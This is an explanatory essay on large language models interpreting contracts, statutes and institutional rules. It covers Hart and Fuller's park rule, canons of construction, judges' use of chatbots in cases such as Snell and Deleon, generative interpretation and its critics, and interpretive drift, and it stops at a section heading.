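# Language models as interpreters of contracts, regulations and institutional rules

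## Legal interpretation and where language models now do it

Legal interpretation is the work of deciding what a binding text means, including whether it covers the case at hand. The standard teaching example is the rule "No vehicles in the park". Judges interpret statutes and arbitrators interpret contracts, while officials and managers routinely interpret regulations and house rules without calling it interpretation. Since about 2023, some of them have put such questions to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that produce an answer word by word from learned probabilities.

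The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the example famous in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart took it as plain that the rule forbids a car, then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people could not communicate rules at all unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These form a "core" of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. In the penumbra, logic can show what follows once a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but not whether it counts. Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" that question.

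The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Their opponents think it an eyesore and cite the rule. Everybody would call the truck a vehicle, yet a ban meant to keep the park quiet or protect people walking there gives no obvious reason to exclude a monument. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck example attacks Hart's core. Fuller had little reason to dispute the penumbra. On Fuller's account, even the car is an easy case only because every conceivable purpose of the rule would keep it out.

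Fuller's second example is harder to dismiss. A statute punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would have been unfaithful to the law.

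Hart's defenders have a reply, at least about the park rule. The legal blog Balkinization (2008) distinguishes a word's dictionary definition from how people actually use it. Nobody calls a baby stroller a "vehicle", so the rule never covered strollers, and we can conclude this without asking about its purpose. This distinction resolves many supposed puzzles, but not the truck, because people do call a truck a vehicle. The car is therefore a clear case, the bicycle is a borderline one, and the truck falls under the rule's words but not its purpose.

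### Words, purposes and presumptions

The ordinary meaning of a text is what it would convey to a competent, non-specialist reader of the language. American judges usually start from it, according to *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators. To determine it, judges consult their own sense of English, dictionaries and, more recently, searchable collections of newspapers and other prose. They set ordinary meaning aside where a statute defines a word or uses it as a technical term.

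Textualism is the view that the meaning of the enacted words governs, even if the drafters intended something else. Its defenders argue that the words are what legislators negotiated and passed, and that judges who look for unexpressed intentions tend to find their own. Purposivism is the view that words should be read to serve the aim of the rule. Its defenders answer that legislatures pass laws to solve problems, and that evidence about the problem can constrain judges more than the text alone.

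The choice of method can decide a case. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents had won a suit under a federal law on the education of children with disabilities, which let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". They also sought to recover what they had paid an expert. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority of the Supreme Court, held that the phrase did not cover expert fees. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, relied on the law's legislative history and purpose to conclude that it did. He admitted that this reading was "linguistically the less natural" but called it "legislatively the more likely". A survey of 42 federal appellate judges, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that most deliberately combine the two methods.

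Both camps use canons of interpretation, the conventional guides to reading legal texts. One is to read a word in light of its neighbours in a list. Another, the rule of lenity, is to resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) stresses that canons are presumptions and sometimes conflict. When a qualifying phrase follows a list, for example, one canon applies it to every item and another only to the last. The Supreme Court has used both. It held that "using a … number generator" qualified both verbs in a definition of equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers. But in a law that listed three kinds of sexual abuse and ended "involving a minor", it applied those words only to the third. A reader who knows both canons must still choose between them, guided by punctuation, structure and how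 similar the listed items are.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct reasonable meanings, and vague when it has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with "harmful", which may refer to bodily, emotional or reputational harm, and vagueness with "tall", which has one meaning but no agreed height at which it begins. A reader resolves ambiguity by choosing a meaning and vagueness by deciding where the boundary lies. Many words require both. A reader who takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm must still decide how much distress is enough. Legislatures often leave a text ambiguous or vague deliberately, to cover events they cannot foresee, to let an agency decide the question, or because more precise wording would not have passed.

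A related distinction is between rules and standards. A rule fixes the result in advance ("65 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves a judgment to the person applying it ("a reasonable speed"). "No vehicles in the park" has the form of a rule, but Fuller's truck shows that even a rule can require judgment.

### Whose meaning counts

A reader of a statute asks what the legislature enacted. The hundreds of legislators who voted for the text had different hopes for it, and most never thought about the case now in court, so both schools look for an objective meaning that a reasonable person would find.

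Open Casebook's *Interpretation* sets out the main provisions of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that starts from what the parties themselves meant. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs, even if outsiders would find it odd. If they attached different meanings, one party's meaning prevails if that party had no reason to know of the other's meaning and the other had reason to know of theirs. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract for horsemeat scraps calls for "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that their trade treats 49.5 per cent as 50, so scraps with 49.5 per cent protein satisfy the contract. A reader, human or machine, who relied only on ordinary English would reach the wrong result, because the answer depends on a trade custom that someone has to supply.

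An institution usually writes, interprets and enforces its own policies, so it can settle a doubt by asking the author or quickly changing the wording. The people subject to a policy seldom had any say in it. Policies can also implement other texts, such as statutes. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to interpret a state law against library books depicting "sex acts" and make its own rules about particular titles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount that the district used ChatGPT to screen the books.

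Another rule of contract law, *contra proferentem*, matters when one side writes all the words. Courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A short guide to the maxim, *Contra proferentem*, quotes the usual reason from Lord Mustill in a 1996 appeal from Hong Kong. He reasoned that whoever puts forward the wording has presumably looked after his own interests, so if the words leave it doubtful whether he gets a benefit, he probably does not. The guide adds that the maxim is itself ambiguous, since the person who "puts forward" a wording might be whoever wrote the document, whoever wrote the clause, or the party who gains from it. Section 69 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, reproduced in Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Contra proferentem*, removes that difficulty for British consumers by giving an ambiguous term the meaning most favourable to them.

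The rule loses most of its force between equals, as in the North Carolina case *Joyner v. Adams* (1987). A developer owed his landlord extra rent unless he had prepared all the land as lots by a set date. When the date came, one lot had water, sewers and roads but no building. The landlord had thought the clause required buildings, or at least ones about to go up, while the developer had thought it required land ready for them. The trial judge found no shared meaning, read the clause against the developer as its drafter, and awarded the landlord $93,695.75. The appeals court rejected the reading against the developer because both sides knew the property business and had negotiated the provision, and nothing showed that the developer had chosen its words. It sent the case back for a finding on what each side knew, or should have known, about the other's understanding.

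### How a language model produces a reading

A parent might ask an LLM whether "No vehicles in the park" covers a child's bicycle. Legal scholars were debating how to interpret this rule long before LLMs existed.

Developers begin with a large network of adjustable numbers and a vast body of text. For each stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. After enough training, "park" becomes a likely continuation of "No vehicles in the". The same process builds up associations around "bicycle" and "vehicle" from traffic codes, insurance forms, news stories and decades of commentary on Hart and Fuller. Janeček and Sartor (2026) conclude in *Legal interpretation and AI* that the program captures legal and social reality only so far as patterns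 in language reflect it. The park rule therefore makes the program look more capable than it would on a clause from last month's by-law, which would have no such commentary behind it.

A network that has only been through this first stage is poorly suited to giving advice. Given the park rule, it might just continue the sign with "No dogs off the lead". Developers therefore train it further, on example answers and on ratings of its replies, to answer questions and to favour some tones and values over others. This further training, called "post-training", accounts for a growing share of recent improvement in AI, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review. Many models now also work through a problem before replying. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes these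 "reasoning" models as generating several outcomes and comparing them before choosing one.

Janeček and Sartor put almost exactly the parent's question to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a model that OpenAI has since superseded. The reply described "vehicle" as a fuzzy word and considered possible purposes for the ban. According to the reply, a ban meant to protect pedestrians probably covers bicycles, while one aimed at noise and fumes probably does not. It also mentioned that traffic codes often class a bicycle as a vehicle, and that a child's bicycle is still a bicycle. For the "safe, most defensible" reading, it recommended assuming that the ban covers children's bicycles unless something expressly allows them. The reply has elements of both Hart's and Fuller's approaches. Its preference for caution, however, is not in the rule's five words and most likely comes from post-training, though a single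 reply cannot prove it.

The prompt is everything the model receives when it is used, including the user's wording and, usually, standing instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user may never see. The question "Is a child's bicycle a vehicle?" calls for a definition, while "Did the town really mean to keep six-year-olds off the paths?" directs attention to the rule's purpose and suggests that the answer is no. A parks department could add an instruction to resolve every doubt in favour of the ban. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests how much the wording matters by systematically varying prompts across a large set of legal scenarios.

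Many legal products also search a collection of documents and paste what they find into the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the search finds a park by-law that defines "vehicle" as a motor-driven conveyance, the child may ride. If it finds the state traffic code instead, where a bicycle is a vehicle, the answer may well change. Retrieval is the best way to supply recent or obscure law that a model lacks, and it makes the choice of documents part of the interpretation. The search has to determine which documents are relevant before the model generates any text, and Janeček and Sartor note that it trades completeness against speed.

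The last factor is chance. At each step the model produces a list of probabilities for the next word, and the software usually draws from that list at random. Suppose the first word of the answer is "Yes" with probability 0.6, "No" with 0.3 and "Possibly" with 0.1. Over ten tries, about three answers will begin with "No". A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares the three probabilities, and after rescaling "Yes" has about 78 per cent, "No" 20 and "Possibly" 2. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely word. A model that writes out its reasoning first makes hundreds or thousands of these draws before it answers yes or no, and an early draw can change the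 ones that follow.

### Systems whose rules programmers wrote

The software does not consult a definition of "vehicle" approved by a responsible person at any step in this sequence. Older legal software relied almost entirely on such definitions. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built "expert systems", in which people wrote the law out as explicit conditions and the program drew the conclusions. Janeček and Sartor show how such a system would handle the park rule. The first line of the program bans vehicles from the park. When John arrives with a racing bike, the program has to prompt him to say whether it is a vehicle, which is the point in doubt. So the programmer adds a second line that classes bicycles as vehicles. The program now prompts John to say only whether he has a bicycle, and then it bans him.

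The second line is an interpretation that the programmer has made in advance for everyone. Tom, a young boy, then arrives on the small bicycle he got for Christmas. A park guard applying the original rule could have let him in, but the program cannot unless someone has written an exception. Hart had described this failure in judges who take a standard case, pick out features such as "normally used on land", "capable of carrying a human person" and "capable of being self-propelled", and treat them as the whole meaning of the word. By that test, an electric toy car is a vehicle but a bicycle is not.

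Later researchers built programs that could compare an argument from ordinary language for banning Tom's bicycle with an argument from purpose for admitting it, and determine which prevailed. A person still had to write both arguments and specify which kind was stronger.

An LLM needs none of this preparation. It will answer questions about Tom's bicycle, a drone or a memorial truck, and it can raise a purpose that no programmer thought of. But nobody can point to the line of code that produced the answer. The old program gave John and everyone like him the same result each time, and a lawyer who disagreed could find the offending condition and have it removed. An LLM may give different readings in response to identical requests, and its explanation of a reading may not describe how it produced that reading. Janeček and Sartor conclude that lawyers should use LLMs as companions and never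 as oracles. Others see more promise in asking an LLM what a contract, statute or other legal text means, which David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel named generative interpretation. They argue that courts could use it to estimate the meaning of a contract in context, at low cost and in a form that others can repeat.

### Adviser, drafter, decision-maker

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the reading next, and on this score LLMs now fill three roles.

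A model acting as an adviser gives its reading to a person, who then makes up their own mind. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court asked ChatGPT in 2024 for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. A model acting as a drafter writes a text that a person signs or sends back, which is how Nevada's unemployment agency planned to use its tool for benefit appeals. When a model acts as a decision-maker, its reading takes effect without anyone's approval. Online platforms come closest to this today. They routinely have LLMs label posts under disputed terms such as "hate speech", as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note, and where a post is removed on the basis of the label alone, the model's reading is the decision. Parties to some American construction disputes can choose an "AI arbitrator", but at its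 launch a human arbitrator still had to review and issue the award.

European law already classifies these uses by their effect. Recital 61 (quoted by Corbo), part of the preamble explaining the aims of the EU's AI Act, calls for a "high-risk" label on systems that help judicial authorities interpret the law and apply it to facts. It extends the label to arbitration and similar procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, and exempts clerical work such as removing names from judgments. Under the recital, AI may support a judge, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The drafter is the hardest to fit into this scheme. An official who rereads the file before signing a machine's draft has made a decision in Hart's sense and taken responsibility for it, but the signature doesn't show whether this happened, and an official with forty drafts to clear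 by the evening may sign without opening the file.

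## Whether a model's answer shows the ordinary meaning of a word

Judges who ask a chatbot what an everyday word means assume that ordinary meaning is a fact about how people use words, that the model's training text records that use, and that the model's answer accurately reflects that record. If all of this is true, the answer is evidence of ordinary meaning in roughly the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, and a court has as much reason to consult it as to consult a dictionary.

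Yonathan Arbel, a law professor and one of the argument's main defenders, summarises it in the University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable*. A model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes, and Arbel thinks judges can draw on the statistical picture of language that results. A favourable review in Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend legal scholarship, adds that a model's representation of a word changes with the words around it, which the reviewer considers a big improvement on searching collections of old text.

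### From a disputed clause to a number

Arbel and David Hoffman began with the insurance litigation over Hurricane Katrina, when the levees of New Orleans broke. Many policies excluded damage from "flood", and policyholders argued that the word did not cover water let in by engineers' negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and two canons of interpretation before holding that the word covered floods whatever their cause.

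Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, studied the same question with embedding models. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, so that related passages get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b* is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure the distance between the exclusion clause and various phrases. "Heavy rainfall" and "severe storm" were closer to the clause than the control phrases, "police" and "tears of joy". The cause of a flood made little difference to the distance. They took this as support for the court, obtained by a cheap and repeatable method.

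"Fire" was also closer to the clause than "tears of joy", perhaps because people also insure against fire. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the distance measures every kind of relatedness. A fire is not a flood, so a term's closeness to the clause cannot by itself show that the clause covers what the term describes.

Their other method is to ask a chatbot directly. One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement between Jennie and Mark Famiglio. Mark was to pay Jennie a sum that rose with the number of full years they had been married "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". Jennie filed after seven years, never served the papers and dropped the case. She filed again after ten. She would receive $2.7 million for seven years of marriage and $4.2 million for ten, so the payment depended on whether "a" petition meant the first one or the one that ended the marriage. A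 Florida appeals court chose the first. It reasoned that if a golf course tells players to stop "when a thunderstorm approaches", everybody takes this to mean the first thunderstorm.

Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 the agreement and asked which date counted if someone files a petition, withdraws it and files a new one a few years later. The answer favoured the second filing, and therefore Jennie. They then used an older model, Davinci-003, to look at the probabilities behind such an answer. After the opening word "The", the model gave "second" a higher probability than "first", and the rest of the sentence followed from that word. They warn against taking these probabilities literally, because a reply that began "The first filing would not control" would also favour Jennie.

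Another difficulty with this example is that the question describes the first petition as withdrawn, and most people would probably think a withdrawn petition shouldn't count. That is a good argument for Jennie, but it concerns what sensible spouses would want and has little to do with how English speakers use the word "a". The model may therefore have given the better reading of the contract without showing what "a" ordinarily means.

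Arbel and Hoffman took more precautions when they tested models on a 1961 royalty contract between Duke Ellington and his record company, EMI. The contract also bound EMI's "other affiliates". Decades later, EMI was using its own foreign affiliates and deducting their fees before it paid Ellington's estate. New York's highest court held that the phrase unambiguously meant affiliates that existed in 1961. Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write twenty versions of the question of whether the phrase included affiliates created later. They ran each version ten times on three models, with the temperature set high enough for the answers to vary. The most common answer was that it did include them.

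They offer this as a check on judges' overconfidence and say that even agreement among powerful models could not decide a case. They also acknowledge that most contract disputes have no known right answer against which to test a method. The models' readings matched the court's on "flood" but differed from the courts' on the prenuptial agreement and the affiliates. Without an independent way to find the right reading, neither result shows whether the method works. Hoffman returned to the problem in *Contract MadLibs*, an essay introducing a further paper with Arbel. He described a common suspicion that AI outputs are "super plausible" but that "you can't quite ever know if they are right".

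### Landscaping, restraint and a dog in a hot car

Judge Kevin Newsom's question about "landscaping" arose in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), in which the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether an insurer owed anything to James Snell, who had sunk a trampoline into the ground and added a retaining wall and a decorative wooden "cap". The policy covered landscaping but did not define it. The trial court reviewed dictionary definitions supplied by the parties and concluded that the work did not qualify. Newsom consulted more dictionaries, but they did not settle the question for him. A definition that required landscaping to be natural would exclude paths and accent lights, and one that required it to be done for looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say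 why.

One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. ChatGPT defined landscaping as "altering the visible features of an area of land" for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it replied that this "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard gave a similar definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline, which it said was landscaping under a broad definition but not under a narrow one. It described the choice between the two definitions as a matter of opinion.

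None of this affected the result. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. Newsom joined that ruling and wrote separately to propose that judges consider models as one tool among several. In retrospect, he also thought his first question had been the right one, because a model, like a dictionary, should help with what a word means, and the judge should apply that meaning to the facts. The replies partly support him. Saying that a trampoline "can be" part of landscaping shows only that the usage is possible, whereas an ordinary-meaning dispute is about what people normally take the word to cover.

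Newsom took up the subject again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) was reviewing a robber's sentence, which the trial judge had increased because the robber "physically restrained" a victim. Federal courts disagree about whether controlling someone with a gun, without touching them, counts as physical restraint. Dictionaries define both words but not the phrase, and a phrase can mean more than its parts, as "white noise" does. Newsom therefore asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". He asked each model ten times, opening a new conversation each time.

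The replies varied in wording, which at first alarmed him. He then reasoned that people stopped in the street would also word their answers differently, and that the "common core" of those answers would be the ordinary meaning. He found that the common core of the thirty replies was the use of tangible force, applied either by the body or by an object. On that reading, pointing a gun is not enough. But his court's earlier decisions, which bound him, had held otherwise, and the court upheld the sentence.

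Asking Claude ten times is less like asking thirty people in the street than it seems, because all ten replies are draws from one set of probabilities. If a model had the usage wrong, it could give the same wrong core meaning every time. The replies in Newsom's appendix are also less uniform than his summary suggests. At least three of Claude's ten include blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. Two other federal appeals courts had upheld longer sentences for robbers who threatened people with a gun and also blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. The replies therefore agree about handcuffs, which nobody disputed, but leave more doubt about conduct closer to the contested cases.

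In a third case, the judges used ChatGPT to find out what people know. A trial court in Washington, D.C., convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car on a 98°F (37°C) day. The city's highest court reversed the conviction in February 2025 because the government had not shown that the conditions made the dog suffer. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the majority and the dissent both cited ChatGPT, and that a third opinion dealt solely with the court's use of it.

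In *Ross v. United States* (2025), which concerned a dog left in a hot car, Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that the government must prove a crime with evidence, "not with appeals to common knowledge". Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, thought the danger was common knowledge. According to the National Law Review, Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it could say beyond a reasonable doubt that an hour and twenty minutes in that heat was likely to harm the dog, and the answer was yes. When he asked about the facts of an earlier case, the answer was that a car was probably worth more than $1,000, but that proof beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors. This suggested that ChatGPT did not simply agree with whatever a judge proposed. Its answer about the dog may well be a fair guide to what most people believe, but it could not settle whether common belief is enough for a conviction, which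 was the question that divided the judges.

### From usage to meaning

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that most textualists regard ordinary meaning as partly an empirical question. But even a perfect record of how people use words would not fully settle what a word covers, because how often people use a word for something is a poor guide to whether the word covers it. People writing about vehicles mention cars far more often than hearses, yet a hearse is plainly a vehicle. Lawsuits tend to be about untypical examples like this, which are a minority in a record of usage.

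A court also has to decide whose usage counts, and from when. Words in legal texts keep the meaning they had when the text was adopted, and Newsom hoped that engineers would find a way to limit a query to a particular period. He also asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", which can mean a knitted cap in parts of the American South and Midland, but the reply mentioned only the sled. A court reading a contract between two Southern hat merchants would need the cap meaning, because the parties' shared understanding governs.

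Another question is how common a reading has to be. Arbel and Hoffman gave three models a loan agreement that barred early repayment and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether its language could reasonably support the borrowers' claim that they were allowed to repay early. The average was about 41. In California, where the case arose, judges hear outside evidence only if the words are "reasonably susceptible" to the reading a party proposes. Arbel and Hoffman do not try to derive from the data what score would meet that test. In discussing the word "flood," they say that deciding how close is close enough is a normative choice for judges.

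### What the training text records

Newsom's best argument is that the training text is varied and hard to manipulate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned from between 400 and 500 billion words, which he describes as ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. Hardly any of the writers had a lawsuit in mind, so there is little reason to suspect that they slanted their words. Anyone who wanted to influence a later case would have to add an enormous amount of text before the developer's training cut-off date.

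The training text is still not a fair sample of English. Newsom concedes that people in poorer and rural communities write less of what ends up online, and that he is unsure exactly what the developers use. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a huge collection of samples from websites, and the companies select from these samples again before training. Arbel and Hoffman mention that some training text is artificial and that its importance is growing. Programs generate this text, so it reflects people's usage only indirectly. Waldon and colleagues, a team of linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, list the belief that training data reflects natural language use as the first of four "myths" about LLMs.

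The training text also contains a great deal about what words mean, in dictionaries, encyclopedias and court opinions, and this may matter more. Arbel and Hoffman note that the Katrina decision had been cited nearly 7,000 times and discussed in almost 2,000 articles and other secondary sources. A model that treats "flood" as covering broken levees may have learned this from homeowners and journalists or from the decision itself. If it learned this from the decision, its answer gives the court's reading no independent support. The models did contradict other well-known rulings, so they do not simply repeat what judges have written, but for a famous case it is hard to tell from outside the model which source its answer reflects.

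### What an answer reports

Even if the record of a word's past uses were complete and fair, a chatbot's reply would not be a report on that record, because the model does not look up or count past uses when it answers. Arbel and Hoffman are clear about this in their discussion of a fertilizer company that had insured itself against burglary. The policy paid only if the burglars left "visible marks" of force made by tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals, and a thief who got into the warehouse left only tyre tracks. Iowa's Supreme Court held that no policyholder would have expected to lose the claim on that ground. When Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 to estimate policyholders' expectations, its answer matched the dissent's view that people would expect to have to show some sign of forced entry.

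GPT-4 attached percentages to its estimates, including 90 per cent for the claim that policyholders would expect payment for a proven burglary by an outsider. Arbel and Hoffman explain that the model produced "90%" because it was the most likely continuation of the text so far. The figure was not based on a survey of policyholders. They also cite research in which models greatly overstated their confidence when asked for it. Any reasons the model gives when asked are also predictions of likely text.

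Post-training further separates a model's replies from the record of ordinary usage, because its purpose is to make them useful and acceptable to users. Waldon and colleagues therefore list as a second myth the claim that chatbots are optimised to make correct statements about ordinary language. The third myth is that chatbots can accurately summarise their own training data. Much better models have since replaced all those used in these experiments, but greater ability does not remove this problem, and more post-training may well move a model's answers further from the record of usage.

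The landscaping replies show how a model's answer can mislead. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping in their brief, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT and Bard both used the phrase "the visible features of an area of land". Newsom was somewhat reassured that the two models' answers were similar and matched his own sense of the word. But the shared wording suggests that both models had simply learned Wikipedia's definition or copies of it. If so, he had in effect consulted the same source twice more after the parties had already cited it. The definition is also very broad. Taken literally, it would count paving a car park as landscaping.

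Waldon and colleagues conclude that judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a legal text means. They deliberately tried to get biased answers and found that very slight changes to a prompt could reverse a result. They do think that debating with a model could help a judge find arguments about meaning that everyone has overlooked. A judge can check such an argument without trusting the model, but cannot do the same with a bare statement of a word's ordinary meaning.

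Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein make a more general objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They distinguish a reliability gap (results change too easily) from an epistemic gap (nobody has shown that the method measures what its users want to know). They illustrate the epistemic gap with an imagined study that surveys people who eat breakfast cereal to determine the surface temperature of the sun. Even with an immense sample and perfect statistics, the study would be worthless. They argue that generative interpretation has the same flaw unless a model's predictions of text match the judgements of the relevant speakers.

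They think fluency hides this gap. Readers used to have some reason to trust a well-written legal opinion, because a judge could hardly produce one without working through the materials. LLMs can produce one without that work, so a persuasive opinion is no longer a sign that anyone has reasoned properly. ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" likewise reads as though a careful lexicographer had weighed the evidence, and it would read that way even if it were wrong. Newsom saw part of this danger and worried about accepting an answer because it matched his own view, but he tested the answer by asking more chatbots.

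The cereal comparison does go too far in one respect. People's opinions about the sun don't affect its temperature, but a word's ordinary meaning comes from how speakers understand and use it, and a model learns from what speakers have written. A model's answers are therefore connected to ordinary meaning, but this doesn't establish how accurately they reflect it. That has to be tested by experiment, just as it took experiments to turn a column of mercury, which responds to heat, into a thermometer.

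Another critic, Catanzaro, calls the whole project a category error, meaning that it treats one kind of thing as if it were another. If that is right, no experiment could justify the project. The objection is stronger against treating the model as an extra speaker of English, whose answers help determine what words mean, than against treating it as an instrument. A barometer can help forecast the weather without being weather, and testing can show whether a model is a good instrument for studying meaning.

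### Dictionaries, text collections and surveys

Proponents mainly reply that courts have to use something, and that the alternatives are not very good either. Newsom describes how Merriam-Webster's editors mark interesting uses of words in what they read. The passages go into a database of more than 70 million words, and an editor uses them to decide how to define a word. Judges choose among dictionaries and seldom explain their choice. Relying on their own sense of English is no safer. In experiments by Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson, which Arbel and Hoffman describe, judges and laypeople both overestimated how many others would read a contract as they did, and judges made this mistake even about other judges.

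Corpus linguistics, the study of word use in large collections of text, uses actual sentences that both sides can inspect, but it handles context poorly. Arbel and Hoffman object that it can compare only short snippets, when the meaning of an insurance clause may depend on a definition ten pages earlier. They knew of only one contracts opinion that had used corpus linguistics. Newsom adds that whoever compiles the collection has a good deal of discretion over what to include.

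A survey fits the theory of ordinary meaning best, since it puts the disputed case to actual speakers. But surveys are slow and expensive, and Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for each one run by the federal government. Few people will study a twenty-page policy for a five-dollar gift card, and in commercial disputes the people whose understanding matters are hard to recruit. Arbel and Hoffman knew of no court that had admitted a survey to establish what a contract meant. They also cite a study estimating that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on one online platform used LLMs to complete a task, so many of the answers to a cheap survey may come from LLMs.

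These are fair criticisms, but a bad dictionary does not make a chatbot's answer more accurate. The older methods also have the clear advantage that an opponent can check their evidence. The opponent can look up a dictionary's preface and other definitions, read the sentences a corpus search returned, or challenge a survey's wording and choice of respondents. Newsom recommends that judges publish their prompts and the replies, as he did. That is more than most judges do with dictionaries, and it lets others see what he asked, but they still cannot see any of the usage that the replies supposedly summarise.

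### Comparing models with people

Proponents also reply that a model can be tested against human answers. The most serious attempt so far is *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), which repeats three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with models in place of the human subjects. It tests whether models can reproduce ordinary people's judgements of what is reasonable, and does not ask them for definitions.

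Such a test can go wrong if the model repeats legal textbooks from its training text, which would reveal nothing about laypeople. The model may also infer what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly, especially if it is given two versions of a story side by side. To address this second problem, Arbel treats each session as a separate subject. This is possible because a model reached through a programming interface, with no memory feature switched on, starts each session without access to what was read or answered in any other. The experimenter assigns sessions at random to different versions of a story and compares the groups, as in a clinical trial. To guard against memorised answers, Arbel used scenarios unlikely to appear in the training text. The three replications together produced about 10,000 simulated judgements.

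The models' answers matched those of human subjects in some cases where people's judgements differ from what lawyers learn. Textbooks on negligence emphasise a cost-benefit test, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. Human subjects gave more weight to whether other people take the precaution, as did the models. In the consent experiment, people thought a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie they judged more important to the person deceived, and the models' answers showed the same paradox. In the contract experiment, people judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. The models' answers followed the same pattern and were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite lawyers.

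This is evidence against the view that a model can only imitate legal prose, because a program that only recited doctrine should have given the textbook's answers instead of the participants'. It is also the kind of comparison with speakers' judgements that Grimmelman and colleagues say is missing. But it doesn't answer Newsom's question. The participants judged carelessness, consent and fairness, and even the contract experiment was about whether a fee would bind the customer, not what a word in the contract covered. A model could do well on all three and still be wrong about "landscaping". The human experiments had also already been published, so a model's training data might have included their findings even if Arbel's scenarios were new to it.

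Arbel warns that models lean towards majority views, may amplify biases and can fall behind as social norms change. A court that wants a typical consumer's view may not mind the lean towards the majority, but it matters in a dispute between members of a small trade or a regional community. Arbel also found that models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and that they exaggerated some effects and understated others. A model could therefore help a judge learn whether people care about the cause of a flood, but it is less reliable on whether most of them would still call it a flood, because that depends on how much the cause matters to them.

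## Interpretive drift, or the same text read differently

Interpretive drift happens when an institution starts to apply an unchanged text differently because the system it uses to interpret the text has changed. Suppose a town puts an LLM on its website to tell visitors what "No vehicles in the park" allows. According to its replies in February, children may bring bicycles. In March the company that provides the service installs a new version of the model, and according to the new replies children may not bring them, although nobody at the town hall has decided anything about bicycles.

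The same effect at the park gate could occur if the council amended the rule, if a court held that a bicycle is a vehicle, which would change the law but not the sign's wording, or if English speakers gradually came to use "vehicle" more broadly. None of these is drift, because something other than the reader has changed. A reply that overlooks the word "No" is an error rather than drift, because the same system would not usually repeat it, whereas drift changes the system's usual answer. Drift can be an improvement. If the February reading was wrong, the March update corrected it, but two families with the same bicycle still got different answers under the same rule.

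Detecting drift requires asking the old and new versions of a model the same question. One comparison is not enough, because LLMs' answers vary even when no model has been updated. They can change when a user repeats a question word for word, rewords it, or asks another company's model. Most of the legal experiments measure this kind of variation, which a careless tester could mistake for drift.

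### A prenuptial agreement and two versions of a model

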